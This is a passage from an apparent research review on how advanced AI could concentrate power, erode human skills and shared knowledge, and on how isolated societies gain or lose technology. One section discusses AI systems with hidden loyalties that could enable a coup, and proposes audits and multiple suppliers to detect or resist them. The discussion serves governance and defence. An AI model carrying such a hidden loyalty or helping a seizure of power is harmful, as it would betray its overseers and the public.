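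Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case. The strongest evidence that governments represent the people they depend on comes from states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive a large income that does not come from ordinary work, at least for some decades. Norway still needs its people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, though, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people.

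### Possible safeguards

A coup would be harder if AI had several owners. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several groups, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. If one supplier's systems had a hidden loyalty, the other suppliers' systems might detect or resist it. Carvalho considers a more favourable case in which advanced AI becomes cheap enough for small organizations to run. AI companies could then no longer threaten to cut anyone off, and every country could have its own systems. The short lag between leading and open-weight models in 2026 makes this more plausible, although the leading systems might still need far more computing power than most countries can afford.

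Competition best prevents a sudden seizure of power, but it makes the gradual loss of influence harder to prevent and could speed it up. Rival companies and states would all have reasons to replace their workers and officials with AI. Carvalho thinks democratic institutions could fail even if no company dominated the AI industry. Kulveit and his co-authors think countries would have to coordinate, since any country that limited AI on its own could lose economic power to those that did not. But Caplan's warning about world authorities would apply to any body strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere.

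Laws could require people to make critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI profits to keep people in important jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules mostly to buy time, because the more income a rule costs, the greater the reward for evading it. India's privy purses show that a promise to people who can no longer defend it may last only as long as the government finds it convenient.

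Auditors could examine AI systems for secret loyalties before anyone put them in charge of weapons or public services. Davidson and colleagues also want more government oversight of the leading AI projects, and rules for how governments use AI. These measures would be most useful against a plot, because an auditor would at least know what to look for. They would be less useful if every system worked as intended and the problem was how many people the systems had replaced. Human reviewers might also need help from other AI systems to understand what they were reviewing.

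People could still withhold their cooperation for some time. Governments rely on most citizens to pay taxes and follow the law without being forced, and software alone cannot repair a power line or guard a building. A plotter or a careless government would therefore need capable robots as well as capable AI to do without this cooperation. Until those robots exist in large numbers, soldiers can refuse orders and workers can strike, so they can demand lasting safeguards from a much stronger position than they might have later.

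### Whether technology would suffer too

A government can lose its independence without its people losing the ability to improve their technology. India's princes had no foreign policy, but many ran better schools than the British did in neighboring territory. Mysore and Travancore had perhaps the best public services of all. In the Rhineland, the old authorities had protected guilds that kept machines out, so removing those authorities may well have helped technology improve. A dominant order that took away only a pre-AI society's weapons and its control of foreign relations could leave most of its workshops and farms to develop as before.

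Direct rule by an AI-run state would be more dangerous for human invention, even if the state did not oppose it. The state could get its revenue and inventions from machines, so it would have less reason to pay for schools or encourage new ideas. Carvalho adds that wealthy groups might keep research to themselves, particularly in fields such as genetic engineering and anti-ageing. People outside those groups would still have their existing books and tools and would probably continue to make some improvements, but with fewer trained researchers and less access to others' discoveries, they would fall further behind.

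The order might also govern well. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI could have less crime and corruption and better public services than people have now. That would help a society adopt better tools, though perhaps not invent them. Indian princes were under pressure to govern tolerably because the British intervened when misrule threatened to cause disorder. That pressure would be missing under an order with AI police, which might face little disorder.

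Badly governed districts in India eventually got schools and roads from a different government, which had to win elections and set out to equalize services across the country. People neglected by a dominant order would have no later government to provide what they lacked.

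## How reliance on AI could slow human invention

People who rely on AI might invent less even if no ruler forbade invention and nobody cut off their supplies. When AI does a task well and cheaply, a person who uses it saves time but may lose the practice that would have led to a new idea. AI might also repeat a narrow set of beliefs back to the people it learned them from, or draw researchers towards subjects where it already works well.

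A decline in people's ability to invent would not necessarily slow technological progress overall, because AI might add more inventions than people stop making.

### Skills that stop paying

Carvalho describes how reliance on AI could lead to what he calls a human productivity collapse. He imagines a school student deciding whether to learn to code. Google DeepMind's first AlphaCode system performed like the median entrant in programming competitions, and its successor, released in 2023, beat 85 per cent of entrants. A student who reads this has less reason to study programming. If enough students give up, the next cohort will be weaker, and the same system might beat 95 per cent of them without having improved. Employers then have more reason to use AI, which discourages later students.

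The loss could spread to other skills, because practice at one task often helps with another. Biologists usually start in the laboratory and historians in the archives, and Carvalho thinks senior researchers would struggle to find new ideas without that training. A student who leaves the mathematics to a machine may later be worse at noticing which problems are worth solving. The loss could also spread between people, because students learn from classmates and children pick up work habits from the adults around them. Mass unemployment in a neighbourhood could therefore harm people who never competed with AI. Each of these losses makes further automation more attractive, and AI might then reach the human level partly because people had become less skilled.

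Carvalho's closest historical parallel is indigenous societies under colonial rule, many of which lost ways of life they had kept for thousands of years. The parallel is a poor guide to voluntary reliance on AI, because colonial governments seized land and children. He presents the collapse as an unlikely extreme, and accepts that AI currently makes customer support staff and programmers more productive. The process would also weaken if AI made skills easier to learn, for example by giving every student a patient tutor.

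There is still little direct evidence of skill loss. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and co-authors in which people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments and produced more similar essays. Budiyono and co-authors report similar harm over a longer period in a study of Indonesian language students. But someone who can't recall an essay may still be able to write one. A better study would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it. Even that would miss the people Carvalho worries about most, those who never learned the skill.

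### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

Acemoglu and his co-authors use a formal model to ask what happens to a society's knowledge when AI gives everyone good personal advice. A doctor needs general knowledge of diseases as well as specific knowledge of the patient, and in the model specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to repair her own system, but she may also post the solution where others can find it, which she can't do if AI makes the repair for her and she never works out the solution.

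General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and tools appear, so a society has to keep renewing it. In the model, the stock of knowledge *K* changes from one period to the next according to

next *K* = 1 ÷ [1/(*K* + *L*) + *d*],

where *L* is the new learning that people share and *d* measures how fast the world changes. If *d* is 0.1, the stock eventually settles at these levels:

| New learning each period (*L*) | Stock of knowledge (*K*) |
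|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 |

Halving the amount of new learning lowers the stock of general knowledge by only about a quarter. But people may then learn even less, because their effort achieves less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that this spiral can end with no general knowledge left only if the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to incentives, is above 4. At an elasticity of exactly 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about 34 per cent. Below 4, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but any society that starts with some keeps some. Above 4, a society that starts with too little eventually loses it all, and if AI is accurate enough, every society does.

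The paper does not measure the elasticity, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out, so its model can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is. There is some evidence for the first step. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has fallen as people have turned to AI, and people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These declines show that people are contributing less to public stores of knowledge, but not that programmers know less, since AI may have answered their questions just as well.

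The model also assumes that people within a generation are identical and that each generation is replaced all at once. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out older people who live alongside the young, and argues that including them would change the paper's main results about stability. Older people who teach a craft keep that knowledge alive when the young have little reason to seek it out, but only while there are still older people who learned it.

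Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that regulators could make AI's personal advice deliberately less precise, with a temporary ban first if knowledge had already fallen too far. *Cognitive Commons* considers this largely unworkable for political and competitive reasons. A dominant order would have no competitors, but it might not care whether its subjects kept learning.

### When AI repeats people's beliefs back to them

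People could also learn as much as before but from a narrower range of ideas. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who choose between drawing on the full range of knowledge and paying less for an AI version that leaves out unusual ideas. In the main version of the simulation, AI covers little more than the middle half of the range. After nine generations, the distance between public belief and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price.

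In the simulation, the narrowing got steadily worse only when each new generation mistook the surviving ideas for everything there was to know. It was milder when people quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable, and minimal when AI left out only very rare ideas. The results therefore depend heavily on how narrow AI's answers are, and the simulation assumes a figure for this. To illustrate this narrowness, Peterson repeatedly asked two language models to list twenty languages, and a sign language came up only once, although about 72 million people use one. Those models were small even by 2024 standards, and a user interested in sign languages could have asked for them.

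AI systems also learn from their users, which creates a loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person takes imperfect measurements, tells an AI system what they believe, and adjusts after hearing its summary of everyone's views. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence again and again. If *N* is the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's opinion and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's, the group becomes permanently certain of something false when

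(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each time opinions pass from the people to the AI and back, their weight is multiplied by four, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. The measurements soon hardly count, and the group keeps believing whatever its early errors suggested. If both weights are 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so old opinions fade and the group finds the truth.

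Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. They also mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people could prevent lock-in. Technology may be better protected than politics or religion, because the people in the model can ignore their measurements more easily than engineers could ignore a collapsed bridge.

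Qiu and his colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. The copies held opinions on four topics from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarizing their views. On all four topics they converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the simulation used copies of a single model and told them how far to trust the authority.

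Their evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had over a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. The researchers used AI to pick out the concepts in users' messages, focused on those to do with morality, politics or religion, and measured diversity by how closely related these concepts were. Diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. At all three of the site's switches to a newer version of a model that they could test, the trend in diversity turned sharply downwards, and the decline lasted. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six of their measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

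A bend in the trend on the date a new version was released makes a gradual change in users' interests a less likely cause. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, so the bend does not show that training on users' conversations caused the drops. The researchers are not yet certain why the drops occurred, and they want randomized experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users. What people type to a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, and the main measure leaves out almost everything they asked about technology.

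Variety among AI systems might help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a second model, in which specialized systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, while replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. A dominant order that gave everyone the same AI would run this risk.

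Reliance on AI may slow invention less if people can reject its answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and co-authors of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off in the long run. Adding AI removed the paradox only if people could override the AI and work out the answer themselves when a copied answer failed. People can do this only if they have kept the skills to solve such problems.

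### Research where the data are

Professional researchers have their own reasons to crowd into the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and checked its classifications against experts'. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

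To compare the range of topics, the researchers mapped every paper so that those on similar subjects lay close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less ground than samples of other papers. Studies that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that they were drawing on the same popular result without building on each other's work. The popularity of a topic and its funding explained almost none of this pattern. The availability of data seemed to matter most, so questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, may be neglected.

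In this large study, the figure of nearly 5 per cent is how much narrower AI papers were than other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much, because AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Most of their data come from before the spread of large language models, which can work with text and may need less specialized data. Some crowding is useful because it helps scientists check results and turn them into practical solutions.

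The figures on research teams may matter more for human ability. Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the number of senior scientists fell much less. This may mean fewer places for beginners. The economist Enrique Ide argues that automating entry-level work could slow long-term growth because beginners learn from working beside experts. However, junior scientists who used AI became project leaders more than a year sooner.

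### Human ability and total progress

AI has already added to what people know. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, earned its developers a share of a 2024 Nobel Prize, and other systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing. AI systems can also write mathematical proofs that can be confirmed by a proof assistant, a program that checks every step.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce real novelty where a machine can check the result. Even then, a proof assistant can't determine whether a theorem is important or whether its formal statement captures the question mathematicians meant to ask. Experts still have to read any proof that no program has checked, and until then a large output of proofs doesn't advance knowledge by the same amount. Checking is slower still in medicine and farming, where it can take a clinical trial or a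 growing season.

Without an outside check, AI that learns from its own output can get worse. Peterson reproduces an experiment in which researchers trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. They gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

If AI can create general knowledge, a complete collapse becomes much less likely. *Cognitive Commons* says it is increasingly difficult to assume that AI cannot. The formula for *K* treats human and AI learning the same. Suppose people cut their contribution from 1 to 0.1 while AI adds 2. The stock rises from 2.7 to about 3.7, although people now produce only about a twentieth of the new knowledge. In the full model, people would also recover some of their interest in learning, because AI's discoveries would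 give them more to work with.

This result holds only if AI's discoveries are public. If the AI's owners kept them secret, everyone else would have only the human contribution of 0.1, and their stock would fall to 0.95. The technological frontier could then advance faster than ever while most people knew less than earlier generations did.

A society that had never relied on AI would escape most of this loss of skill, though it would miss AI's help. The greatest danger is to a society that relies on AI for a generation or two and then loses access to it. Its textbooks might survive, but few people would ever have practised what was in them, and it might lose whole techniques, much as some small, isolated populations have.

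## What happens to societies that are cut off or stay apart

A society on its own would have to invent for itself and preserve the techniques it already had. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* argues that both are harder for small, isolated societies, which have fewer inventors and are more likely to lose complex techniques through bad luck or incomplete teaching. The minimum population needed depends on the technology, and the evidence is disputed.

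### More people, more inventors

Inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) builds a model on this fact. In its simplest version, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. If a million people improved their technology by 0.01 per cent a year, ten million would improve theirs by 0.1 per cent.

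Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that for most of history better technology fed more people without making them richer. Population growth should then speed up as the population rises. Growth did speed up, from about 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.07 per cent between then and 1600, and to 2 per cent in the 1960s.

The early figures are rough, and other causes could have produced the same acceleration. Kremer therefore also compares regions that had almost no contact after rising seas flooded the land bridges between them around 10,000 BC. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have developed technology faster.

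| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer ranks the technology of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in 1500 in the same order as their land area, and puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 24. On Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

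Four or five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in climate and in the wild plants and animals that people could farm. When Kremer fits the model to the Old World, it predicts a population density in the Americas less than a sixth of the estimate in the table, but it correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly rise.

A society's population size is linked to its level of technology only when it has no contact with other societies. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich despite its small population because it can use inventions from elsewhere. Ancient Britain fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Even rare contact then brought technologies that its own people had not developed, with immigrants introducing farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

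### How a population can lose a skill

When Europeans reached Tasmania, its people used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, bird nets and fishing spears with several prongs. The Tasmanians' ancestors had also made bone tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so.

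Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains this without assuming any difference in people's mental abilities. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

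where α is how far the most common copy falls short of the original, β is how widely the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. A larger group is more likely to produce an exceptionally good copy.

Skill holds steady when the two parts of the formula cancel out, which happens at a critical population of

*N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α/β is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and the critical population is about 620. If α/β is 9, the critical population is about 4,550. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the number of learners required by 2.7. With β set at 1, the table shows what happens to three skills if the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000.

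| Difficulty (α/β) | Critical population | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 620 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | +0.1 | −1.5 |

The easiest skill keeps improving after the fall, though more slowly, while the other two decline. This fits part of the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. It also explains why reinvention might not help, since a technique recovered by a gifted individual would decay again if too few people were there to learn it.

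Nobody has measured α and β for Tasmanian tools, and *N* is uncertain too. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children, and assumes that men and women learned different skills. This gives an *N* of about 1,000, or 800 without older people. But in 1833 Henry Melville, a newspaper owner in the colony, estimated that 20,000 people had lived there before the British came. With his estimate, the same method would give an *N* of about 5,000, enough to maintain even the hardest skill in the table.

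Henrich's comparisons with other places are more persuasive than any single value of *N*. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived even further south than the Tasmanians, yet they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools, and they also had sewn canoes and fishing nets. A cold maritime climate like Tasmania's therefore doesn't by itself make complicated tools useless. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi lived in the tropics, on two islands 50 kilometres from the Australian coast, and had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools.

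People elsewhere in the Pacific also lost technologies. The people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only flimsy bamboo craft. The people of the neighbouring Banks Islands also lost the skill of making canoes but had partly recovered it by the mid-nineteenth century, so such a loss is not always permanent.

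### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and Henrich's reading of the evidence. They argue that bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and bark canoes, which is not what we would expect if a small population loses its most difficult skills first.

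This objection is strong. Much of the contrast with the mainland could have arisen because mainland Australians kept inventing after the separation. Henrich allows for this when he says that Tasmanians "lost, or never developed" various tools. That would support Kremer's argument about the number of inventors more than Henrich's argument about decay. Even the loss of fishing is uncertain, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals.

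Vaesen and his co-authors also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the population effect disappears when people learn only from their parents. They add that people can make up for the loss of gifted teachers by practising more.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*. With *p* at 0.1, skill rises or falls a tenth as fast, but the critical population stays the same. The effect disappears only if nobody copies a better performer outside the family, which is hard to believe of any society. Vaesen himself had concluded in an earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), that Henrich's model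 "largely withstands" such tests.

The reply leaves the details of the Tasmanian case for another paper and says that the theory depends little on that case. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but Tasmania remains a doubtful example of a society that declined because it was small.

### Tests in the Pacific and the laboratory

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool in each society and the working parts of each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a bamboo crab trap had 16. In general, islands with fewer people had fewer and simpler tools. Malekula had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71.

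Ten societies is a small sample, and other studies disagree. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population size. Four of the others found that tools were more complex where the food supply was riskier. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures for groups that were in close contact with their neighbours. A band of 500 people that exchanges ideas with 20 similar bands can learn from far more than 500 people. Islands are a better test of the theory because the sea limits this exchange, though it does not always prevent it.

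The results may also depend on how people get their food. *Tool use as adaptation* describes research in which environmental risk best predicted the tools of North American hunter-gatherers, while population size mattered more among farmers and herders. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* finds that the effect of population among farmers and herders remains after allowing for risk. A pre-AI society would almost certainly farm, so the results for farmers and herders are more relevant. But larger societies also have more specialists, who can spend years on one craft. Vaesen and his co-authors note that neither of the two supportive studies separated the effect of specialists from the effect of population itself.

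Experiments can control group size, but only for short tasks. Derex and co-authors (2013) had groups of two to 16 people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were more likely to improve their designs and to keep making both tools. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite for paper planes. Planes flew further over the generations when participants could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four, even though they then had better planes to copy. The extra examples may have overloaded their memories. A larger population therefore helps only if learners can pick out what is worth copying and remember it.

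A modern country of ten million has far more people than any critical population in the table, but *N* is only the number of people who learn a particular skill from one another. A few dozen people might know how to make a certain jet-engine part or vaccine ingredient. Manuals and drawings would make their skill easier to copy, and specialists have more time to practise, so a modern society wouldn't necessarily lose skills as Tasmania did. The techniques most at risk would be those with few practitioners and poor written instructions.

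### Slower progress and no progress

Suppose an isolated society avoids such losses. Its technology would then keep improving, but perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. Kremer sets out an equation by the economist Charles Jones that helps to show how slowly. In Jones's version, new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so a constant number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. If *A*₀ is the starting level of technology, *A* its level after *t* years and *g* the initial annual growth rate, then

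(*A*/*A*₀)^*b* = 1 + *b* × *g* × *t*,

where *b* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 3 and *g* is 1 per cent. After a century the right-hand side is 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 100 = 4, and the cube root of 4 is 1.59. Technology has risen by 59 per cent, compared with 170 per cent if growth had stayed at 1 per cent a year. Annual growth has slowed to 0.25 per cent, but it never reaches zero. After a thousand years, technology would be about three times its starting level.

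Suppose this describes a world of 8 billion people, and an enclave of 10 million is cut off from it. If research effort is proportional to population, the enclave starts with 1/800 of the world's growth rate. The last column of the table gives the enclave a higher starting rate by assuming that research output rises only with the square root of effort, perhaps because researchers in a large world often duplicate one another's work.

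| Isolated population | Gain in a century, output proportional to effort | Gain in a century, output rises with square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% | 3% |
| 100 million | 1.2% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 11% | 27% |
| 8 billion | 59% | 59% |

An enclave of 10 million people would need 80,000 years to achieve the 59 per cent that the whole world achieves in a century, or about 2,800 years on the more generous assumption. This is relative stagnation as defined earlier, but in daily life it would be hard to distinguish from absolute stagnation.

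The calculation assumes that the enclave starts with the world's best technology, devotes the same share of its people to research, does not grow, imports nothing, and forgets nothing. Changing these assumptions could change the result a great deal. An enclave that started well below the frontier but had good libraries could improve for decades by using known methods. It could also concentrate on a few urgent problems, such as crop diseases.

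Forgetting would have the opposite effect. In the first version, new ideas add only about one part in 80,000 to the enclave's technology each year, so its technology would decline if it lost more than that. Kremer makes the same point in a footnote about Tasmania and Flinders Island, saying that a small enough population can have zero or negative progress if technology can decay. He thinks this matters little for the world as a whole, but it could matter a great deal to a small enclave.

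Population growth would eventually help. In Jones's model, the long-run growth rate of technology is the population's growth rate divided by *b*, whatever the population's initial size. If the enclave's population grew by 1 per cent a year, its technology growth would approach 0.33 per cent a year. However, getting halfway to that rate would take more than five centuries, by which time the enclave would have over 2.5 billion people. It would probably run out of land long before then.

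### Choosing what to adopt

Most pre-AI societies might live beside a more advanced society and take some of its technology, as the Amish do in North America, rather than be completely isolated. Each Amish congregation sets its own rules. Many forbid members to own cars but let them accept lifts, or keep grid electricity out of the house but allow workshop tools that run on compressed air. They usually decide by considering how a device would affect family and community life.

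Amish workshops and farms have changed a good deal over the past century, even though the Amish have few professional researchers and their children normally leave school at about 14. By the enclave calculation, they should hardly advance at all, but they can adapt their neighbours' inventions and buy parts from them. They also use modern hospitals, and a state with a modern army protects them. A pre-AI society with the same relationship to a dominant order could keep advancing at a pace it chose, but it would be very vulnerable if the order stopped selling to it.

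### Muskets in New Zealand

Māori communities had less freedom to refuse guns, because their rivals could buy them. In 1821 Hongi Hika, a leader of the northern Ngāpuhi people, returned from a voyage to England and Sydney with several hundred muskets and led devastating raids on tribes that had few. Other tribes quickly traded flax and food for guns and redesigned their fortified villages with trenches and covered firing positions. By the late 1830s muskets were common across the country.

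Māori, whose ancestors had been isolated for centuries, adopted guns quickly, and their new fortifications show that they improved on what they received. But they still depended on foreign traders for the guns and most of their powder, and from 1845 the colonial government restricted arms sales. People can become expert users of a technology within a generation without being able to make it, and its suppliers then keep considerable power over them.

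### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan went further after 1868, when the Meiji government replaced the shoguns. It abolished the lords' domains, hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. It also had many technical works translated, which required new words for machines and processes that had no Japanese name.

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), the economists Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein ask whether this translation helped Japan industrialize. They reason that an engineer who couldn't read about a new process in his own language would struggle to use it. If so, translated technical books should have helped most in industries where there was the most to learn from recent patents.

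They find that countries around the world shifted towards those industries only if technical knowledge was available in their own language. Japan at first looked like other countries that lacked such knowledge. This changed only after Japanese readers had about as much technical literature as German readers had in 1870. The timing and the comparison between industries make it less likely that general reforms, such as the abolition of the domains, explain the whole result. They do not rule out other policies that favoured the same industries at the same time, such as hiring foreign experts.

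Japan differed from the Māori in scale as well as policy. It had more than 30 million people, many of whom could read, and a government able to pay for translations that no single firm would have found worthwhile. Size evidently still helps a society that has contact with others, because a larger society can spread the cost of learning over more people.

### Size, contact or permission

For a society that is small compared with the rest of the world, contact probably matters most. In the first version of the enclave calculation, doubling the population from 10 million to 20 million would raise the gain in a century from about 0.12 to 0.25 per cent. Absorbing 1 per cent of the outside world's research would have the same effect as adding 80 million people, raising the gain to about 1.1 per cent. Contact can also produce inventions that neither society would have made alone. *Greater than the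 sum of its parts?* models populations that develop separately and then combine their techniques into new ones when people migrate between them.

Contact does little for a society if its own ruler or a foreign power forbids it to adopt what it learns. Tokugawa Japan knew something of European science through Dutch traders for two centuries, but it did not industrialize until its government changed. A dominant order can give permission very easily and, with good surveillance, can perhaps withhold it with little difficulty. Permission may therefore be the condition most likely to change suddenly.

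The kind of contact matters too. A pre-AI society that received only finished machines would be roughly like the Māori who bought muskets, and could benefit as long as the supply lasted. One that also received explanations its own engineers could follow would be closer to Meiji Japan, and could keep building on what it had learned if the order later closed its borders.

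## How technology spreads under different political systems

Over the past two centuries, most countries have had some contact with the societies that invented new machines, and few governments banned those machines outright. Poor countries still fell much further behind. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares 17 countries it classes as Western, including Japan, with the rest of the world. Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Differences between political systems might explain part of the widening gap, but only if they affected when technologies arrived or how much people used them.

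### How researchers measure diffusion

The crudest measure of a technology's spread is whether anyone in a country uses it. This measure suits the distant past, because archaeologists can often establish that a people had iron tools but not how many. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches used a finer measure for hybrid maize in the American Midwest, the share of land planted with it. That share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve.

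The share of adopters does not measure how much each one uses the technology. An office with one computer counts the same as an office with a hundred. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) finds that technologies do not follow the S-curve when the measure includes intensity of use.

Later studies therefore estimate the adoption lag and the intensity of use separately. In simplified form, the curve they fit to each technology in each country is

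log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *D*),

where *t* is the number of years since the invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The steady growth *b* and the curvature *c* are the same everywhere, while *a* is higher in countries that use the technology more. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, and lower intensity moves it down. The full version also allows for each country's income.

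Few records show when the first tractor or telephone reached a country, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from the curve of the technology's later use. Use grows fast just after a technology arrives and then slows. If *t* is the year of observation and *D* the year of arrival, an extra year adds 0.18 to ln(*t* − *D*) five years after arrival, but only 0.02 after fifty. A curve that is flattening quickly therefore points to a recent arrival. The method fails if the records begin too late to show the flattening, which is one reason only 65 per cent of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to use.

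### Shorter delays and wider gaps in use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The average lag was 130 years for textile spindles, 49 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

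The delay shrank everywhere, and it shrank fastest outside the West. But the gap in how much people used each technology grew. The trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fit to their estimates imply roughly the following:

| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Use in other countries, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
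| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The evidence is much stronger for shorter lags than for falling relative use. Outside the West, the year of invention accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in lags but only 11 per cent in intensity. Individual technologies can be far from the trend. The average country in the sample used cars, invented in 1885, about 27 per cent as intensively as Western countries did. For the internet, invented almost a century later, the figure was about 47 per cent.

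Comin, Hobijn and Rovito seem to find the opposite. They report that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Both findings can be true, because poor countries may catch up in tractors while a larger gap opens in a newer technology.

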